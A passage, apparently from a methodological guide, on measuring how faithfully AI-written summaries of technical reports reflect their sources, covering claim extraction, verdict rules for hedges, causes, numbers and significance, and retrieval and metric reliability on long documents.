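| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 57.3% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 56.2% | 78.4% |

Claimify and VeriScore both rarely invent claims, and at about the same rate, but VeriScore misses 44 percent of the verifiable elements, so a faithfulness test that used it would not catch mistakes in those elements. DnD misses few verifiable elements but keeps four out of five unverifiable ones. A judge given "The results were encouraging" as a claim will probably find that the report neither supports nor contradicts it, and the model's unsupported rate will rise because its text included an opinion. About 3,000 of DnD's claims also did not follow from the text they came from.

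The methods differ much less on context. Claimify's lead is statistically significant when the search engine is Google, but with Bing it is not clearly better than VeriScore. Even with Claimify, missing context changed the verdict or led to the wrong evidence for about one claim in five. These searches covered the web, where a vague claim can match unrelated pages. A search within one report has fewer wrong passages to match, but a long report with a pilot, a main study and several subgroups still has many.

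Metropolitansky and Larson also tested Claimify with parts removed. Coverage fell from 83.7 to 54.4 percent without the selection stage, which removes opinions and other uncheckable material, and to 75.9 percent without disambiguation. Neither change significantly affected the context measure. Someone building a simpler extractor should therefore keep the selection stage.

### Whole sentences or atomic claims

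An atomic claim makes a single assertion. Builders can break a summary into atomic claims or have the judge assess each sentence whole, and the choice can change the score a great deal. Take this sentence from a summary of the job-training report:

> The programme significantly raised employment, full-time work and insurance coverage.

The report supports the parts about employment and full-time work, if "raised" means only that participants did better than controls. It contradicts the part about insurance, where the p-value is 0.23. The sentence therefore scores 0 out of 1 when checked as a whole, but 2 out of 3 when split into atomic claims. Adding the easy claim "The evaluation had 1,200 participants" to the summary would raise the atomic score to 3 out of 4 without correcting the mistake about insurance.

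The result also depends on how the extractor handles the word "significantly". It may produce "The programme significantly raised employment", "The programme raised full-time work" and "The programme raised insurance coverage". A judge could well accept the last of these, because coverage was 22 percent among participants and 20 percent among controls. The score would then be 3 out of 3, because the extractor would have removed the summary's only mistake.

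Atomic claims are useful mainly because they show where the error is. An editor who learns that the claim about insurance is unfaithful can go straight to it instead of checking all three outcomes in the sentence. Judges also seem to agree more on smaller units. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) asked five models for biographies and for facts about subjects such as mountains and chemical elements. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers against Wikipedia, and GPT-4o regraded samples of them. The two agreed on 89 to 92 percent of claims but only 82 to 85 percent of sentences. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that sentences are harder to grade because one sentence can contain both correct and incorrect claims.

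In the same experiment, the grader accepted 72 percent of claims but only 46 percent of sentences in the biographies that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote. Part of the gap arose because Bouchard and colleagues left subjective claims out of the claim score but kept every sentence in the sentence score. Most of it probably arose because sentences averaged about five claims each. If errors occurred at random, only about 20 percent of five-claim sentences would be free of them. The higher figure of 46 percent suggests that errors cluster in certain sentences, or that the grader overlooks small errors in long ones.

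Atomic claims also have no natural smallest size. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a statement about California banning plastic bags could be reduced to "California exists". In the job-training example, an extractor could add "There was an evaluation" and "The evaluation had controls", and each addition would improve the model's score. Metropolitansky and Larson cite earlier studies in which finer splitting did not consistently improve fact-checking, and they leave atomicity out of their criteria.

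Checking whole sentences avoids extraction mistakes because no extractor is needed. A qualifier such as "may" or "among people with jobs" stays next to the words it limits, and lists stay together. Bouchard and colleagues discuss a sentence that lists the professions of the comedian Katherine Ryan. A checker can test the whole sentence by asking "What professions did she hold?", which has one complete answer. There is no good question for testing the atomic claim that she was an actor, because "What was her profession?" has several right answers. In most of their comparisons, whole sentences worked better than atomic claims for methods that check text by asking questions about it.

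A sentence may still depend on its neighbours. ContextCheck, a method published in the 2026 Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, works on whole sentences and uses the surrounding text as context. A judge can read "They did better on full-time work as well" after the sentence about participants and work out who "they" are, so no program has to rewrite the sentence and risk inserting the wrong group. But the verdict covers the whole sentence, so a sentence with one wrong outcome out of three counts as unfaithful.

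A checker can judge both whole sentences and the claims within them. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes a program that writes summaries of several news articles and checks each sentence twice. It tests whether the cited passages support the whole sentence, then splits the sentence and tests each part. A sentence has to pass both tests, because a judge that reads only the whole sentence can miss an unsupported clause at the end. For technical reports, it is sensible to give verdicts on atomic claims but show the judge the original sentence and its neighbours alongside each one, so that it can detect when a claim has lost a qualifier such as "may".

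### How much extractors differ

Two extractors can produce very different lists of claims from the same text. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) had six models extract claims from the same source articles. GPT-4o averaged 22.4 claims per article and Gemma-27b averaged 14.0. The researchers warn that scores based on such claims are best compared within one extractor. If a summary contains one unsupported claim, the unsupported rate is 7 percent when the extractor finds 14 claims and less than 5 percent when it finds 22. The rate is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the extractor and the number of claims per summary, and a benchmark that changes its extractor has to score the old models again.

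Some of the difference comes from claims that an extractor misses. *Peerify* compared extractors on peer reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5-mini reached an F1 score of 0.915 and o4-mini 0.895, compared with 0.707 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. About 89 percent of the claims Qwen3-4B extracted were good, so its F1 score implies that it found only about 59 percent of the claims it should have found. *Peerify* still used Qwen3-4B to build its benchmark, because extraction takes many model calls and the stronger models cost more. That is reasonable for collecting test claims, since a missed claim only makes the collection smaller, but in a writing test a missed claim leaves part of the model's answer unchecked.

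Manual reviews have found low error rates in claims extracted from simple text. Two researchers on Bouchard's team compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 answers they came from. One claim misstated its answer, 13 (about 3 percent) could not stand alone, and the extraction missed three claims. The error rate was higher in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), where GPT-4o-mini split answers to trivia and common-misconception questions into claims of at most 15 words. An inspection of 50 examples found extraction errors in up to 8 to 12 percent of claims. The common errors were claims that still contained two assertions or made sense only with the rest of the answer.

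Even 3 percent is a problem when comparing two models whose rates of unsupported claims are 6 and 8 percent, especially if one of them writes longer sentences that are harder to split.

### Why technical prose is harder to split

The answers in these reviews are mostly simple facts. A claim such as "The mountain is 4,000 metres high" has no qualifier for an extractor to lose. *Peerify* notes that scientific claims often depend on assumptions, data and experimental conditions that a checker has to read together. When an extractor splits a sentence from a technical summary, it may keep the condition in one claim but drop it from another.

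The table gives three examples. For the last one, suppose the job-training report adds that employment was 41 percent in both groups by the third year.

| Sentence in the summary | Claim after a careless split | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare support may have made it easier to take a job and contributed to the difference in employment. | Childcare support contributed to the difference in employment. | The "may" covered both verbs but stayed with the first, so the verdict changes from supported to not settled. |
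| Among people with jobs, the share working full time was the same in both groups. | The share working full time was the same in both groups. | The report supports the sentence but contradicts the claim, which now covers people without jobs as well. |
| In the third year, participants were still more likely than controls to have a job. | Participants were more likely than controls to have a job. | The report contradicts the sentence but supports the claim, so the model's mistake goes unnoticed. |

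Extraction errors can make a model look worse or better than it is, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

Claimify may not prevent the problem with time periods. Metropolitansky and Larson acknowledge that it can flag an unclear phrase such as "next year" but may miss a sentence that gives no time period at all. Flagging every such sentence would leave too little to check. They also mention bullet points, whose meaning often depends on an introductory line that the extractor may not receive. In a summary of the job-training report, the bullet "Childcare support for all participants" could describe what the programme offered or what the evaluators recommend for the next programme.

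Some design choices that work for short answers are risky for claims about research reports. A limit of 15 words per claim is ample for trivia, but "Among participants who answered the follow-up survey, 22 percent had health insurance one year after the programme ended" has 18. To meet the limit, an extractor might leave out the survey or the date. *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool for answering questions about scientific papers, extracts claims from one paragraph at a time and tells the model to use only that paragraph. If the restriction to people who answered the survey appears only in an earlier paragraph, the model cannot include it in the claim.

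An extractor can also add too much context. Guan warns that it may fill in the wrong person, time or place, and that a claim with too much added detail can become impossible to verify. If the job-training programme appears in the extractor's training data, the extractor might add the name of the state, which the report does not give. The extractor should take context only from the model's text and the request the model was answering.

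Guan's program stores a verbatim quotation with every claim it extracts from a news article and drops the claim if it cannot find the quotation in the article. It found 97 percent of the main model's quotations and about 90 percent of those from the open model Llama 3.1 70B. A reviewer can then compare the claim with the quotation in seconds to check that they mean the same thing, which the match alone does not prove. A faithfulness benchmark can allow the same check on a model's summary by storing each claim beside the summary sentence it came from.

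Before trusting an extractor, a builder should have people review a sample of the claims it extracts from summaries of technical reports. The sample should include plenty of sentences with hedges, subgroups and dates, because a random sample may contain few of them. Reviewers should also read the summaries themselves, because the list of claims won't show what the extractor missed.

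## Deciding whether a report supports a claim

Two annotators will apply the three verdicts differently unless they share a test. In the careful-reader test, they decide whether someone who accepts everything in the report must accept the claim, must reject it, or could do either.

A report can contradict a claim without explicitly denying it. The job-training passage puts employment among participants at 48 percent, which contradicts a claim of 45 percent even though it never denies that figure. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, also treat direct conflict with a stated fact as contradiction. They point out that a lack of support is a weaker condition. Every contradicted claim lacks support, but many unsupported claims conflict with nothing in the source.

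A report's silence therefore usually leaves a claim unsettled, as with hourly wages in the job-training passage. Claims about the report itself are an exception. "The report recommends extending the programme to other states" is false if the full report contains no such recommendation, so an annotator who has read all of it can mark the claim as contradicted. The same silence leaves "The programme should be extended to other states" unsettled, because that claim is about policy rather than the report's contents.

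### Inference and background knowledge

Few claims repeat a report word for word, so annotators need to know how much they may infer from the text. Sarkar and colleagues propose classifying support by type. The table applies their types to the job-training passage.

| Kind of support | Claim | What the reader adds |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Employment was 48 percent among participants. | Nothing |
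| Paraphrase | Just under half of the participants had a job. | The ordinary meaning of the words |
| Deduction | Most participants did not have a job. | A subtraction |
| Deduction resting on an assumption | 576 participants had a job. | The assumption that the percentage covers all 1,200 participants, including any who did not answer a survey |
| Induction | Similar programmes in other states would raise employment. | A step from one programme to others |

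Sarkar and colleagues asked four commercial systems for the quarterly revenue of a fictional company whose report gave "total revenue" of 847.2 million dollars. One system repeated the figure and another rounded it to "over $847 million". Another dropped the word "total", which assumes the user meant total revenue. A yes-or-no check would pass all of these answers, although a careful reader might recheck the last one.

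People building a faithfulness measure can safely accept quotation, paraphrase and deduction as support. If a deduction rests on an assumption, they should accept it only if the assumption is in the report, for instance in a note that all 1,200 participants answered the survey. They should not accept induction, because a reader can accept every figure about a programme in one state and still doubt that it would work in another.

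Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CogniBench*, took their standard for inferences from the law. A witness who felt the rain gives direct evidence that it rained. A witness who saw wet umbrellas on a train gives circumstantial evidence, and the court has to judge the inference. Tang and colleagues put up to three questions to any statement that goes beyond its source:

1. Is it plausible? If not, the statement is "misleading".
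2. Does it follow from the source? If not, it is "speculative".
3. Is it the only reasonable conclusion? If not, it is "reliable", and if so, it is "unequivocal".

The claim "The training gave participants more confidence in interviews" is plausible, but it is speculative because nothing in the job-training passage supports it. "The results are more convincing for employment than for health insurance" is reliable. The p-values support it, but a reader who cares more about how the evaluators measured each outcome could disagree. "Most participants did not have a job" is unequivocal.

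Tang and colleagues would judge a fictional chat character by the first question, an ordinary assistant by the second, and a system that gives medical or legal judgements by the third. The careful-reader test for "supported" is about as strict as the third question. A benchmark that also accepts reliable statements will pass more of a model's own evaluations, and its builders should say that they accept such statements.

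Annotators also need a limit on how much background knowledge they use. Under the guidelines of *HalluDetect* (2025), a benchmark for legal chatbots, annotators accept advice to see a lawyer as common sense, but they flag any phone number or address missing from the source, even if it is correct. Tang and colleagues noticed that a language model used as an annotator could accept true facts missing from the source, so they added a counterexample to its instructions. In the counterexample, the source describes a French writer as a far-right politician, and the claim names the party he joined. The model should reject the claim because the source doesn't name the party, even if the party fits the description.

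A sensible rule for research reports is to let annotators rely on word meanings, arithmetic and standard conventions of the field, such as treating p < 0.01 as statistically significant, but not on outside facts about particular people, places or programmes. For example, a report that omits the national figure does not settle the claim "Employment among participants was below the national average", even if the annotator knows that figure.

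### When one part is wrong

Even after extraction, a claim often has several parts, such as a place, a group and a number. Valjakka and colleagues, who labelled short answers to factual questions, failed an answer for one false detail even if its main point was right. *HalluScore* (2026), another question-answering benchmark, is more lenient. Its annotators still label an otherwise sound answer "no hallucination" and record the inaccurate words separately.

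The strict rule suits claims about reports, because someone may quote the whole claim. If any part is contradicted, the whole claim is contradicted, even if the report leaves other parts open. If no part is contradicted but the report leaves one open, the claim is not settled. "In Ohio, 48 percent of participants had jobs" is not settled, because the passage does not name the state, while "In Ohio, 45 percent of participants had jobs" is contradicted. Recording which part failed, as *HalluScore* does, takes little extra time and shows an editor what to fix.

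### Two, three or more verdicts

A benchmark with only two verdicts has to group unsettled claims with either the supported or the contradicted ones. Suppose a report supports 80 of a model's claims, contradicts 5 and leaves 15 unsettled. The model's error rate is 20 percent if the benchmark counts unsettled claims as errors and 5 percent if it doesn't.

The measured error rate can depend heavily on which unsupported statements count as errors. In *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark for summarizing scientific papers at several lengths, entailment between the levels exceeded 89 percent and contradiction stayed below 0.4 percent for every model. The error rate is therefore below 0.4 percent if only contradictions count, but could be up to 11 percent if everything without support counts. Tang and colleagues had annotators grade sentences from conversations that language models wrote from Wikipedia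 passages. Of the statements that went beyond the source, 62.2 percent were speculative and 2.6 percent misleading, so the error rate among them is 64.8 percent if speculation counts as an error and 2.6 percent if it does not.

Merging scores can also change which system looks better. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested programs that search for documents and write reports with citations. A judge scored each main conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). On one set of research questions, 60 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 55 percent for the open system QUEST, a gap that could be chance. But only 6 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's conclusions scored 4 or more, compared with 12 percent of QUEST's. A reader who saw only the share scoring 3 or more would miss that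 QUEST made serious overstatements about twice as often.

The definition of support matters just as much when a program gives the verdicts. Valjakka and colleagues had seven language models label 900 answers that people had already labelled for factual correctness. In some instructions, they told the models to reject anything the reference answer did not support, and in others to reject only contradictions and false details. In most comparisons, the models agreed more closely with the human labels under the second kind of instruction, because they stopped rejecting true additions. A faithfulness benchmark must instead tell its judge to mark additions as unsupported even when they are true.

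Finer categories can separate harmless departures from serious ones, as RAND's six categories are meant to do. Sarkar and colleagues argue that finer categories would also help readers decide what to check most closely, since people may stop questioning a sentence once it is labeled "supported". Singha Roy and colleagues add that a conclusion can leave out a condition that changes its meaning even when every source cited for it supports it.

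Sarkar and colleagues concede that a scheme with many categories may be too fine for annotators to apply consistently, or too abstract to help readers. Their category for support that rests on an assumption is especially hard to limit, because almost any inference can be described as needing an unstated premise. They want the smallest set that annotators can tell apart and readers can use, but they have not yet tested one. Agreement also depends on how annotators choose a category. It rose from 91.5 to 96.2 percent when Tang and colleagues had annotators answer questions in order instead of choosing among all the labels at once.

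Splitting a category after annotation requires people to read everything again, but merging categories does not. A practical approach is therefore to collect three verdicts and add a short code for the kind of problem, such as "scope" or "number".

### Rules for research reports

The table below applies the careful-reader test to changes that models and people often make when they restate research. For the claim about the main reason, suppose a later chapter quotes caseworkers who hold that view.

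| Change | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A possibility becomes a cause | Childcare support caused the difference in employment. | Not settled |
| One state becomes all states | The programme raises employment in every state. | Not settled |
| A finding becomes a recommendation | States should offer childcare to trainees. | Not settled |
| A quoted view becomes a finding | Childcare support was the main reason for the difference in employment. | Not settled |
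| Acceptable rounding | Nearly half of participants had a job. | Supported |
| Rounding past a threshold | At least half of participants had a job. | Contradicted |
| Percentage points become percent | Employment was 8 percent higher among participants than among controls. | Contradicted |
| "Not significant" becomes "no effect" | The programme had no effect on health insurance coverage. | Not settled |

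### Hedges and causes

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) distinguishes hedges, words like "might" that signal caution, from boosters, words like "clearly" that signal conviction. An annotator should first find the sentence in the report that makes the same point as the claim, and then compare these words. If the evaluators wrote that childcare support "may have" been a factor, the report does not settle the claim that it was a factor. But the report contradicts the claim "The evaluators ruled out childcare support as a factor", because they left the possibility open.

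Causal verbs need their own rule. The passage compares participants with controls but does not explain how people ended up in each group. If the more motivated applicants joined the programme, they might have found jobs anyway. The passage therefore supports "Participants were more likely than controls to have a job", but it does not settle the claim "The programme raised employment" if "raised" means "caused a rise". The full report could settle it by drawing that conclusion or by describing a design that justifies it, such as a lottery for places. Builders who want to accept "raised" as a loose description of the difference need to say so in the guidelines.

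A model can also make a finding sound too weak. Under strict logic, the report supports "Participants may have been more likely than controls to have a job", but the word "may" hides a clear result. If the benchmark never records such cases, a model can improve its score by adding "may" to every sentence. Annotators can mark the claim as supported and add the code "understated".

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models raise or lower the certainty of scientific claims when rewriting them. They gave models single sentences from scientific papers and asked for a version in the style of a newspaper report. Another model then judged which version sounded more certain. GPT-5.4 changed the certainty in 46 percent of sentences, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash made half of the sentences more certain. GPT-5.4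 did so in only 15 percent and more often made them less certain. Published news stories about the same findings changed the certainty in 24 percent of cases, although journalists had more context and different aims.

These percentages are rough, because people agree only weakly about which of two sentences sounds more certain. When Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty, five smaller models still changed the certainty in an average of 42 percent of newspaper-style rewrites, down from 64 percent.

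### From one study to everyone

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether models broaden the conclusions of the papers they summarize. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them based on abstracts and 600 on full medical articles. Two coders marked a text as generalized if its conclusions had at least one of three features:

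- a statement about a whole category without a number or a word such as "many", as in "job training helps unemployed people"
- the present tense for a result
- a recommendation

They compared each summary with its source and did not ask whether the source's own conclusions were justified.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. When the models were simply asked to summarize the abstracts, 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained one, as did 46 of DeepSeek's, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies raised the number to 87 for DeepSeek and 80 for ChatGPT-4o, but lowered it to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the full articles with summaries that experts had written for the medical digest *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as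 high in the models' summaries.

Odds are the number of texts with a feature divided by the number without it, and comparing them can make a difference look larger than it is. Peters and Chin-Yee describe the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to generalize, but the number of texts that did so rose from 20 to 89, which is less than a fivefold increase. Singha Roy and colleagues repeat the phrase "nearly five times more likely" when they cite the comparison with the experts, so their statement is faithful to the paper even though the wording is loose.

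The study's figures also differ from rates of unsupported claims, because they include changes of tense. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated", and the coders counted the change. Most readers would probably accept the summary as a fair account of the study's conclusion. Another change was much more serious. A trial found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" and left out the doses and the period. A faithfulness benchmark should fail a claim that extends a result to people, places, times or treatments outside the study. If only the tense changes, the benchmark should record the change without failing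 the claim.

*Generics in science communication* (2026) offers a possible reason for the broad statements: language models may rate sweeping scientific claims as more credible than people do.

Later tests differ on how well newer models avoid overstatement. On one set of research questions, Singha Roy and colleagues found that 27 percent of GPT Sol 5.6's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 51 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. A common fault was turning a result from one experimental set-up into a general rule. These shares may be too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62 percent of the judge's scores of 3 or more. The systems were also combining many sources, which is harder than summarizing one report. Supplying the full text of the cited documents, with instructions to match the strength of the evidence, cut Claude Sonnet 5's share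 from 61 to 25 percent.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026). Each gave 75 long answers about papers on microbes and cancer, and reviewers found no invented or distorted content. Zero in 75 is still compatible with a true error rate of about 4 percent. Specific questions also probably leave less room for broad statements than an open request for a summary.

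Users cannot rely on lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to solve the problem. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of zero cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76 percent, while Belem and colleagues found that it made changes in certainty more frequent. The two teams measured different errors in different models.

### Recommendations and other people's views

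A finding may be a good reason for a recommendation without being enough to establish it. A reader can accept that childcare support may have helped and still oppose paying for it, because the passage gives no costs and does not compare it with other uses of the money. The passage therefore does not settle the claim "States should offer childcare to trainees". If the evaluators recommend childcare, the claim should name them, as in "The evaluators recommend that states offer childcare to trainees".

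Research reports also contain many statements that their authors do not endorse, such as interview quotations, summaries of earlier studies and objections that they go on to reject. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a way to store such statements word for word without committing to their truth. Annotators can likewise separate the statements a report only relays from those its authors endorse. A report that quotes caseworkers saying childcare support was the main reason supports the claim "Caseworkers saw childcare support as the main reason". It supports "Childcare support was the main reason" only if its authors also adopt that view.

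Rules from other benchmarks may not transfer here. In *HalluScore*, annotators label an answer as a hallucination if it contains a phrase such as "many people believe". That rule may make sense for questions with known answers, but it would wrongly label an accurate summary of an opinion survey as a hallucination.

### Numbers and significance

Annotators can treat a number as exact to its last digit unless the claim includes a word such as "about". The passage supports "about 50 percent of participants had a job" but contradicts "50.0 percent of participants had a job". A claim of "50 percent" without such a word is harder to judge because some readers will take it as a round number. Counting it as contradicted is simplest, because the report gives the figure to the nearest percent and the writer could have done the same. Annotators may convert units if the conversion is fixed, as from weeks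 to days. Converting dollars to euros requires an exchange rate and a date from the report.

The gap between 40 and 48 percent is 8 percentage points, or 20 percent of the controls' figure. People often write "8 percent higher" by mistake, but that would mean employment of 43.2 percent. Peters and Chin-Yee make a similar mistake when they describe the effect of asking for accuracy. ChatGPT-4o's excess of generalized summaries over abstracts rose from 45 to 60 in every hundred, which they call a 15 percent increase. The increase is 15 percentage points, or a third.

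Misreading statistical significance causes more serious mistakes. The job-training report supports "The difference in insurance coverage was not statistically significant", but it neither supports nor contradicts "The programme had no effect on coverage". With 1,200 people in each group, the data are compatible with coverage among participants being anywhere from about one percentage point lower to about five points higher. The report contradicts "Coverage was identical in the two groups", because coverage was 22 percent among participants and 20 percent in the other group. It supports "Coverage was 2 percentage points higher among participants" as a description of the people in the study.

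Researchers sometimes treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence that there is no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced generalized conclusions in 40 of 100 summaries, twice as many as the abstracts contained. The difference was not significant (p = 0.064), and Peters and Chin-Yee write that the tendency to overgeneralize "was not observed" in Claude models. An annotator should mark "Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not differ significantly from the abstracts" as supported and "Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not overgeneralize" as not settled.

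The threshold for significance can also vary within a paper. In the draft of their article, Peters and Chin-Yee set it at 0.025 for comparing models with abstracts, to allow for multiple tests, but they list ChatGPT-4.5, with a p-value of 0.047, among the models that differed significantly. The list supports the claim that ChatGPT-4.5 differed significantly from the abstracts, but the stated threshold contradicts it. Annotators should use the threshold set in the report, and use 0.05 only if there is none.

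### Reports that disagree with themselves or change

Conflicts between a report's text and its tables are common enough to need a rule. In the introduction to *CogniBench*, Tang and colleagues write that existing detectors score 31 percent lower on inferential statements than on factual ones. But in their results table, three of the six detectors score higher on inferential statements, and the average over all six is 38 for inferential statements and 31 for factual ones. Peters and Chin-Yee write that asking for accuracy increased overgeneralization by up to 15 percent, but their table shows DeepSeek's rate rising from 26 to 67 percent.

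Sarkar and colleagues leave open how to show readers that a source conflicts with itself. For a benchmark, the detailed result should normally decide the verdict, because authors usually write the introduction and summary from it. If the summary of the job-training report gave employment among participants as 49 percent and the results table gave 48, the report would support 48. The same applies to qualifications. If childcare support helped according to the summary, but only "may have" helped according to the chapter on childcare, the verdict should follow the chapter.

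Tables can be wrong too. The draft by Peters and Chin-Yee gives 33 out of 200 as 15.5 percent, when it is 16.5. An annotator can settle this case by arithmetic, but in other cases often nobody outside the research team can tell which figure is wrong. Annotators should then mark the report as inconsistent on that point, and the builder should leave the claim out of the score. Claims that say where a figure appears, such as "The summary gives employment as 49 percent", are still easy to check.

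A report can also have several versions, so a verdict on whether it supports a claim means little unless readers know which version was checked. Tang and colleagues posted the first version of *CogniBench* on 27 May 2025 and the fourth on 25 June, and the conference version followed in July.

Builders should save the exact file, record its date and give the same file to the annotators, the models and any judge. They should also decide in advance whether a separately published correction counts as part of the report. When a new edition appears, they can compare it with the saved file and recheck every claim whose evidence, including any note or definition that affects the figure, has changed.

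## Finding the evidence in a long technical report

An annotator or judge can apply these rules only after finding the parts of the report that bear on the claim. Suppose the job-training passage summarizes a 200-page report. A table in chapter 4 puts employment among participants at 48 percent, a note at the end of the chapter limits the figures to people who answered a follow-up survey, and an appendix defines employment as at least one hour of paid work in the previous week. Someone who reads only the table may accept the claim "48 percent of all participants had a regular job". But the report neither confirms nor contradicts that claim, because the figure leaves out people who didn't answer the survey and may include people without regular jobs.

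Showing that a report leaves a claim unsettled takes more work than showing that it supports one. A single sentence can support "The programme offered childcare", but a checker has to cover every page, including the appendices, to conclude that the report does not give the cost per participant. A search for "cost" that finds nothing proves little, because the evaluators may have written "expenditure per trainee". Language models may be especially weak at noticing missing information. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could detect what someone had removed from a text. They did poorly, and did worse when less was missing. Marking the gaps with placeholders helped a great deal, but reports do not mark missing information this way.

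### Checking against retrieved passages

The cheapest procedure shows the judge only the passages that look relevant.

1. A program cuts the report into passages, which may be single sentences, and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It converts the claim in the same way.
3. It selects the *K* passages whose numbers most resemble the claim's.
4. The judge scores how well each passage supports the claim, and the program keeps the highest score.

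Mujahid and colleagues apply this to each sentence of a summary and then average the results:

score(*sⱼ*) = maxₖ *M*(*sⱼ*, *dⱼₖ*), with *k* running from 1 to *K*

summary score = [score(*s*₁) + score(*s*₂) + … + score(*sₘ*)] / *m*

Here *sⱼ* is one of the summary's *m* sentences, *dⱼₖ* is one of the *K* passages retrieved for it, and *M* is the judge's score for that sentence and passage. Each sentence gets the score of the passage that supports it best, and the summary's score is the average of its sentences' scores.

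The maximum score works well when one passage is enough to check the claim. For "Employment was 48 percent among participants", a judge might give 0.95 to the passage with the figure and 0.05 to each of four unrelated passages. The maximum is 0.95, but the four unrelated passages pull the average down to 0.23.

Using the highest score from any single passage works badly when the claim needs several passages. For example, a table, a note and an appendix may each support one part of the claim "Among participants who answered the follow-up survey, 48 percent had done at least an hour of paid work in the previous week". The judge might give each of them 0.3, so the highest score would be 0.3 even though the three passages together fully support the claim.

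Taking the maximum score can also hide a contradiction. If the executive summary loosely states that participants "did better on employment and health insurance", a judge may score it 0.8 as support for the claim that they did significantly better on insurance. The table with the p-value of 0.23 scores near zero, so it doesn't affect the maximum.

A judge that reads all the retrieved passages together can combine them, but only if the search has found them all. If a search finds each of three passages 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it finds all three 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Real searches can do much worse. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) cut 609 news articles into 6,296 passages and used questions that each needed two to four facts from different articles. The ten passages most similar to the question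 contained at least one of the facts for 82 percent of questions, but all the facts needed for only 19 percent. A single report has fewer wrong passages to choose from, but a similarity search can still easily miss a note such as "Survey respondents only", because it has almost no words in common with a claim about employment.

When the search misses the evidence for a claim, a supported claim looks unsettled. Banerjee and colleagues also asked five models questions about 11 research papers, giving them either the full text or retrieved passages. With passages, the models declined to answer 24 to 40 percent of the questions that the papers did answer, compared with 13 to 18 percent with the full text. There were only 38 such questions, so the figures are uncertain. A judge given passages that lack the evidence would likewise count a supported claim against the writer.

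Retrieval does much better on short sources. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave a judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11 percent of the source. The judge still found 98 percent as many errors as it did with the whole source, but its false complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, presumably because some of the support was in the omitted text.

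### A stress test on long documents

Mujahid and colleagues used the maximum-over-passages score to test six automatic metrics on long documents. They had no human verdicts on the summaries, so they tested for consistency. If someone rewords a summary without changing its meaning, its score should stay the same.

BARTScore estimates how likely a language model is to generate the sentence given the passage. SummaC-Conv and SummaC-ZS both use entailment models but combine the results differently. AlignScore uses a model trained on several tasks to rate how well two texts agree. UniEval has a language model answer questions about the summary, and MiniCheck is a classifier that predicts whether a text supports a sentence.

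GPT-4o rewrote every summary in seven ways: paraphrasing it, simplifying its sentences, replacing words with synonyms, using a narrower vocabulary, shortening it, introducing negations that should keep the meaning (such as "not uncommon" for "common"), and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source. The three collections contained 260 summaries of science-fiction stories (with sources averaging about 6,100 tokens), 351 summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights (about 10,800 tokens), and 100 answers that drew on several computer-science papers (about 14,700 tokens).

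The table gives average scores for the court judgments, where the metrics were least stable.

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Negations added | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
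| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

Paraphrasing alone cut AlignScore's average by more than a quarter, so a benchmark that used AlignScore would give higher scores to models that stay close to the wording of the source. Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source raised five of the six averages, probably because a copied sentence matches its source almost perfectly. MiniCheck and UniEval were much steadier, except when GPT-4o added negations.

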